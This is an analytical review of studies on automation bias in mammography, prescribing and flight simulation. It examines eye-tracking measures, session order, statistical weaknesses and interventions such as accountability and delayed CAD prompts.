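The British readers made 0.47 fixations per second, each lasting roughly 0.56 seconds, so fixations filled only about 26% of the reading time. This is another reason for caution, because people looking at a still image normally spend most of the time fixating, with only very short jumps between fixations. It is unclear what happened in the other 74%. The software may have counted only unusually long fixations, or only those in certain parts of the image, or the tracker may often have failed to detect the eyes. The reading time may also have included time spent looking elsewhere,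 such as at a form.

The abstract does not define a fixation, but AuntMinnie describes the cameras as recording "maintained gaze over specific image areas". If only some areas counted, the fixation rate could have fallen because readers spent more time looking outside them. If only long fixations counted, the rate could have fallen because some fixations became slightly too short to count. Neither change would necessarily mean that readers searched less of the breast.

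Even with a standard definition, fixations per second would be a poor measure of thoroughness. For an earlier experiment, the Dutch radiologists had read their 150 examinations without AI in three different orders. They averaged 53, 49 and 54 fixations per examination, but the rate was about 1.9 per second in all three orders, because they made fewer fixations when they finished sooner. A complacent reader who gives up after ten seconds could therefore have a normal fixation rate. The total number of fixations or the coverage of the breast would be more likely to show that the reader had stopped early.

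The statistical evidence for the gaze changes is also weaker than the p-values suggest. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.001 for the length of fixations, which is lower than an exact test on ten readers can produce, so the researchers probably compared individual readings or fixations. Measurements from the same person tend to be alike, and a test that treats them as independent exaggerates the certainty of the result. The p-value for the fixation rate was 0.03. If the researchers tested both measures on all four kinds of case, they made eight comparisons, and a simple correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

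### The same images a second time

In Taib and colleagues' study, the readers always read the images without AI first, so any change between sessions could be due to the AI, to having seen the images before, or to something else that changed in the six weeks between them. Gommers and colleagues used the same order. Their radiologists had also read the examinations three times for the earlier experiment, so the session with AI was apparently the fourth time they had seen the images.

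Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gommers and colleagues, since coverage rose with boxes on chest radiographs but fell with AI on mammograms. However, Matsumoto and colleagues showed the boxes in the first session, whereas Gommers and colleagues provided AI in the second. Readers in both experiments covered less of the images in the later session, so the apparent disagreement about how AI affects search could be partly due to familiarity.

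Familiarity can't easily explain all of the Dutch results. The radiologists sped up on low-risk examinations and slowed down on medium-high-risk ones, but practice should have made them faster on both. Remembering the images is also unlikely to have raised their accuracy, because nobody had told them which women had cancer. Gommers and colleagues add that other experiments, which balanced the order of sessions, found similar improvements with AI.

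Hall quotes the researchers in the British experiment as finding that correct AI output did not alter fixation behaviour. This counts against a general practice effect, especially since there were 26 correctly marked cancers, almost twice as many as the software missed. But a correct prompt could draw extra looks to the cancer and so hide a general decline. Cases with neither cancer nor prompts would be a better comparison, but there were only six.

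The changes in recall decisions suggest that readers required stronger evidence before recalling a woman. The median reader's recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers that the software missed, and from 79% to 61% for healthy women with false prompts. A stricter standard would lower both rates even if readers searched the images in the same way. But the rate fell more for the missed cancers, so a uniform shift in the standard probably isn't the whole explanation. The absence of a prompt may have contributed to the larger fall, since readers can reasonably treat it as evidence against cancer when software is usually right.

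The false prompts may have reassured readers too. The threshold was so low that a region with a score of 10 out of 100 counted as a false positive. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three prompts, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. If the readers could see the scores, they may have taken these prompts as a sign of low suspicion. That would explain the otherwise surprising finding that false prompts improved specificity.

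### A follow-up with the sessions in random order

Another experiment in Gommers's thesis avoids the fixed order by randomising the order of the sessions. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations in three sessions at least 18 days apart. They had no AI in one session, had to click to see Transpara's marks in another, and saw the marks from the start in the third. In both AI sessions, they saw the risk category immediately.

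The researchers deliberately included many examinations that the program had judged badly. They counted its output as wrong if a cancer scored below 43 or an examination without cancer scored 43 or more. The numbers of examinations in the first two rows are worked out from the published percentages:

| | No AI | Marks after a click | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 9 cancers with wrong AI output | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
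| Specificity, 39 healthy examinations with wrong AI output | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| AUC, all 48 examinations with wrong output | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| AUC, 102 examinations with correct output | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the radiologists tended to rate the examinations of healthy women as more suspicious than those of women with cancer. They did this even without AI, so the examinations that the program got wrong also misled the radiologists. AI output made the ratings significantly worse on these examinations and significantly better on the others.

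The fall in AUC shows that wrong output can do harm when the order of sessions is random, but it is less clear how many cancers the radiologists missed because of it. Their recalls of the nine cancers fell from 22 out of 81 readings to 16 and 10, but neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their detection rate could not have fallen by 32 percentage points, because they found only 27% of these cancers without AI, whereas the British readers had found 71% of theirs.

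Unlike in the British experiment, false positives did not make these radiologists more accurate. Specificity on the wrongly flagged examinations fell slightly, though not significantly. The two experiments' results may differ because of the order of the sessions, or because Transpara marked only regions with scores of 43 or more.

The radiologists did not appear to rush when they used AI. Their reading times averaged 32 seconds without AI and 35 seconds in both AI sessions, and the differences were not significant whether the AI output was correct or wrong. They may still have spent less time searching the unmarked areas, which average reading times would not show. The researchers recorded eye movements in all three sessions and planned to analyse them by whether the AI was right. Because the sessions were randomised and the AI's errors are known, these recordings could test the search explanation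 better than either of the earlier experiments, though the AI missed only nine cancers.

### Editorials and everyday screening

In an editorial on the 2025 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on several of the laboratory studies of visual search, objected that half of the women in the experiment had cancer. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes his estimate that about 0.4% of women in North American screening have the disease. Even if AI removed half of the mammograms before a radiologist saw them, prevalence among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, radiologists in ordinary screening might search much more briefly after seeing a low-risk label than they did in the experiment.

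Wolfe also pointed out that the program alone did better than the radiologists who used it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes him as saying that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". He suggested using the software to sort cases, because it could be set to flag every cancer in the test set while clearing half of the normal mammograms. On those 150 examinations, the radiologists lost accuracy by departing from the program's judgement, whereas the usual worry about complacency is that people check automation too little. More checking would therefore not necessarily have helped.

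The British test set made the opposite mistake more likely. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases and missed 35% of the cancers. If none of the missed cancers had a prompt anywhere, 14 of the 20 cases without prompts had cancer, and readers should have been especially suspicious of them. In ordinary screening, nearly all women whose mammograms have no prompts are healthy. A reader who expected the same in the test would have made many errors on these cases, and the size of the loss can't be assumed to apply in the clinic. Sánchez classes the result as a signal because the experiment was small and deliberately included many software errors.

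Hall's 2026 report adds that Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience with AI, and that the experiment used only one company's software. The Dutch radiologists in the 2025 experiment had practised on only 10 to 20 examinations beforehand. With months of daily use, readers could come to trust the software more and search less, but they could also learn which cancers it tends to miss and look harder for those. In an editorial that AuntMinnie also quotes, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for studies in varied clinical settings as radiologists gain experience with AI.

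Paola Clauser, in another editorial on the British experiment, worried that radiologists who are used to accurate software might not notice when it gets worse, for example after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Such tests could reveal an increase in missed cancers whether radiologists had stopped looking for them or had seen them but dismissed them because the software did not mark them. Clauser also asked for research on how automation bias arises and for particular care in training residents, who may learn to read mammograms with the software already on.

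## Experiments that change how much people check

Most of the evidence on sampling and errors comes from people who chose how much to check, so differences in skill or trust could also explain the errors. If low sampling causes errors, an intervention that makes people sample more should reduce them, and the added sampling should account for the reduction.

To support that claim, an experimenter needs three observations:

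- People sample more after the intervention.
- They make fewer errors.
- Errors fall mainly where people obtained evidence they would otherwise have missed.

An intervention meant to change how much people check can also make them less willing to agree with the aid. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, for example, tested the effect of telling people that CAD can fail. People who hear this warning may search harder, or they may search as before and dismiss more of the software's advice.

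The invented numbers below show how both can produce the same fall in errors. In each column, 100 students receive the same wrong diagnosis.

| | No intervention | Only checking changes | Only willingness to agree changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who check completely | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Errors after a complete check | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Errors after an incomplete check | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
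| All errors | 58 | 36 | 36 |

Researchers can also use responses to correct advice to tell whether people have become less willing to agree or have seen more evidence. People who are less willing to agree should reject more correct advice as well, while those who have seen more evidence should mostly reject wrong advice.

Real results would be less clear than those in the table. The 40 students who check completely only because of the intervention may understand the readings less well than the 40 who would have checked completely anyway. An experimenter could avoid this problem by displaying the decisive reading automatically in randomly chosen trials, so that skill and motivation do not determine who has it on the screen.

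In the capsule experiments, training with wrong diagnoses, an early failure and sleep loss were each associated with more checking, but none of the experiments isolated the effect of the extra checking on errors.

### Answering for one's decisions

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem can be without intervention. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

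Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They steered no better than students without the aid, so they did not put the attention they saved into steering.

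In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of failing to consider other information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

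The second observation is this fall in errors. More sampling is a natural explanation for the fall in omission errors, because when the aid doesn't announce an event, people have no advice to reject and must notice the event themselves. Accountability might also make them act on what they see without waiting for the aid. For commission errors, the researchers' own explanation does not rule out the rival account. A participant who expects to justify a decision may look at the gauges more often, or may look just as often but give the aid's instruction less weight.

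Accountability did not work as well with professionals. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that imposing it on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling, so it may simply be more common among careful pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise framed its results around people who perceived themselves as accountable.

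### Prescriptions with missing and false alerts

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 medical students prescribed lists of drugs for fictional patients. Each list included one drug that was unsafe for the patient, which the students had to leave out. They could look up any drug in a reference built into the prescribing software. The software logged what they opened and for how long, which gives a clearer record of checking than glances at a gauge do.

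Each student worked through six scenarios: two without alerts, two with correct alerts and two with wrong ones. When the alerts were wrong, the software flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one. The researchers had told the students that alerts could be wrong and instructed them to trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
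| Opened the reference for the unsafe drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed the unsafe drug after opening its reference | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening its reference | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Prescribed it overall | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |

The students still opened the reference for the falsely flagged drug 48.9% of the time, about as often as they looked up the unsafe drug when there were no alerts. The software seems to have directed their checks to whatever it flagged and away from everything else.

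Those checks helped only partly. Students wrongly left out the safe drug in 51 of 111 cases (45.9%) when they had opened its reference, and in 96 of 116 (82.8%) when they had not. By coincidence, the percentages for the unsafe drug were the same.

Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused some of the errors. The researchers controlled the alerts, but the students chose whether to open references, so the comparison between those who did and those who didn't is observational. Eleven students never opened a reference, and 34 opened at least one in every scenario. These groups may have differed in knowledge or diligence. However, stable differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent on references, so consistent carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

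The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how much reduced checking could explain. Students prescribed the unsafe drug 30 percentage points more often with wrong alerts than with none. Suppose that the only change had been how often they opened its reference, and that they otherwise erred at the rates seen without alerts:

0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% = 54.1%

That is 7 points above the 47.1% without alerts. If the calculation instead uses the error rates seen under wrong alerts, reduced checking accounts for about 12 points. Either way, failure to open the reference explains less than half of the increase, assuming that students who opened it were otherwise like those who did not.

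The rest of the increase comes from higher error rates in both groups. Students who didn't open the reference had to rely on their own knowledge whether or not they had alerts, yet they did much worse when the alerts were wrong. They may have thought less about drugs that the software had not flagged. The false alert may also have misled them. Every scenario contained one unsafe drug, so students who thought they had found it had little reason to look for another. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that putting both kinds of software error in the same scenario makes their effects hard to separate.

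The researchers also varied the length of the list, which provides a separate test. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references when they had three drugs to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight. Based on the median times for the whole task, that is very roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug on short lists and 8 seconds on long ones. Students did not make more errors on long lists. When the alerts were wrong, they prescribed the unsafe drug 79.2% of the time on short lists and 75.0% on long ones.

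The students cut their total reading on long lists, but they opened the reference for the unsafe drug about as often as on short ones, with no significant difference. This fits an explanation based on whether people check the decisive evidence much better than one based on how much they check overall, so the result is weaker evidence against the sampling explanation than it first appears.

In this experiment, wrong alerts reduced checks of the unsafe drug and increased errors, which were most common among students who had not opened the decisive reference. The alerts also changed what the students believed about each drug, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of checking. Making students open the decisive reference would be a better test, but getting people to check is difficult. Lyell and colleagues note that automation bias has been hard to reduce, even with prompts telling users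 to verify.

### Boxes at once, on request or after a first search

Delaying the aid until people have searched for themselves can also change how they check. Kunar compared three ways of presenting CAD in two experiments, each with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms. In each condition they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which showed a cancer. As in the earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, a red box marked 60 of the cancers correctly, was in the wrong place for 20 and was missing for the other 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

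Each experiment had two sessions. In one, students saw the boxes immediately. In the other, they answered first. They could then ask to see the boxes in the first experiment, whereas in the second they always saw them and answered again.

| | Boxes at once | Boxes later |
|---|---|---|
| On request: missed cancers | 26% | 32% |
| On request: false alarms | 30% | 17% |
| After a first search: missed cancers | 29% | 21% |
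| After a first search: missed cancers with a correct box | 6% | 11% |

Students requested the boxes on only 34% of images, which probably explains why they missed more cancers when the boxes were optional. They did not request them significantly more often when a cancer was present. Letting people decide when they need help therefore works poorly if they can't tell which images are difficult.

Showing the boxes after a first search reduced misses overall with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Misses did not change significantly on images that contained a cancer but had no box.

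The sampling explanation does not easily account for this pattern. If the first search had made people examine the images more thoroughly, they should also have found more cancers on images without a box. The second look was also brief, averaging 0.52 seconds compared with 1.25 for the first, so Kunar doubts that the boxes prompted a careful new search. The students' criterion became more lenient, particularly with misplaced boxes, but their overall sensitivity did not change.

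Kunar suggests that students who saw a box after answering "absent" thought the software had found something they had missed. Some may then have changed their answer to "present" because of harmless tissue inside the box, which would have counted as a correct detection because students never had to point to the cancer. But changing answers this way should also have raised false alarms on healthy images with boxes, and these did not rise significantly. Alternatively, students may have found some cancers before the misplaced box could distract them and then kept their first answer.

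Errors clearly fell in the experiment. However, it did not record the students' gaze or measure which areas they searched, and errors did not decrease on the images where extra search seemed most likely to help. A change in the students' willingness to answer "present" explains the results at least as well as more searching does.

Students missed a higher proportion of correctly marked cancers when the boxes were delayed, which is a real drawback. Kunar proposes that students who had already answered "absent" tended to stick to that answer and dismiss the box. The provisional decision that Alberdi and colleagues discussed for mammography could have the same drawback, since readers who have committed to an answer are less influenced by correct prompts as well as wrong ones.

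Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how good the software is. If it correctly marks a share s of cancers, then

overall miss rate = s × miss rate with correct boxes + (1 − s) × miss rate otherwise

The reported 21% and 29% imply that delaying the boxes stops helping once s reaches about 85% if those figures are weighted by the number of cancers of each kind, or about 74% if they are plain averages over the three kinds. The software in the experiment marked only 60% of cancers, whereas ImageChecker marked around 90%. If miss rates for each kind of cancer stayed the same, showing ImageChecker's prompts immediately would lead to fewer misses overall than delaying them. The rates could change, though, because people might rely more on better software.

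### A safety net under the first search

Requiring readers to search a mammogram before they look at the CAD prompts could also make that first search worse, because readers may treat the software as a safety net. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*. They recorded reduced coverage in searches before CAD, which supports the claim that the first search gets worse.

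Kunar replies that students found more cancers when they searched first than when they saw the boxes at once. This is good evidence that searching first led to fewer misses, but it doesn't answer the objection. Everyone in the experiment expected to see boxes at some point, so the first search can't be compared with a search by people who expected none. Searching first could have led to fewer misses even if that first search was careless, because showing the boxes at once has its own problems.

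The students' behaviour in the first experiment gives some reason to take the objection seriously. Kunar excluded one student who had responded in under 0.2 seconds, too fast for a real search, on most images in the session with optional boxes. Of the remaining students' data, 14.3% were excluded as outliers. Kunar therefore encouraged people in the second experiment to take time to search before responding, and the share of excluded data dropped to 1.1%. This was sensible, but it also discouraged the carelessness that the objection predicts. The same instruction would not necessarily produce as much effort from busy readers in a hospital.

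Du-Crow and Kunar could both be right. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers alone but only 70% in a first search when prompts will follow, and that a correct prompt rescues half of the cancers missed in that search. If the software marks 90% of cancers:

| | Reading alone | Search first, then prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers found | 80% | 85% |
| Unmarked cancers found | 80% | 70% |
| All cancers found | 80% | 83.5% |

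The prompts help the reader do better overall, but the reader misses 50% more of the cancers that the software fails to mark than they would without prompts. In this example, the software gives a net benefit as long as it marks more than two thirds of cancers.

### Changing when radiologists see AI marks

Experiments with students who spend about a second on each image can't show how radiologists would respond to a delay. Much recent work with radiologists varies whether AI output appears rather than when. For example, Matsumoto and colleagues compared chest radiographs with and without the AI's boxes. In the 2025 Dutch mammography experiment, readers always had to press a button to see the AI's marks.

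*Sharper screening*, a trade summary of that Dutch experiment, suggests that the button may help protect radiologists from automation bias. To show this, the researchers would need to compare the button with marks visible from the start.

The gaze data are also compatible with the radiologists searching less because they could call up the AI's marks. Before they switched on the marks, their gaze had covered less of the breast than in a whole reading without AI. But the difference could have other causes, because this compares part of a reading with a whole one, and the radiologists had already seen the program's risk category.

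Gommers's later experiment, with nine radiologists and the sessions in random order, varied when the AI's marks appeared. For the nine cancers that the AI scored too low, correct recalls fell from 22 out of 81 without AI to 16 when the marks appeared after a click and 10 when they were visible from the start. This pattern is consistent with early marks doing the most harm and a delay preventing part of it.

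Average reading times were the same in both AI sessions, so the click did not make radiologists read for longer. They could still have searched different areas. The gaze recordings could show whether they did, and whether any extra looks fell on the cancers they went on to recall. Nearly all of these experiments lack that observation.

However, the difference between 16 and 10 recalls is too small to rely on. If the true rates were 20% and 12% and the readings were independent, an experiment would need about 330 readings per session of cancers that the program got wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With nine radiologists, that would require about 37 such cancers instead of nine.
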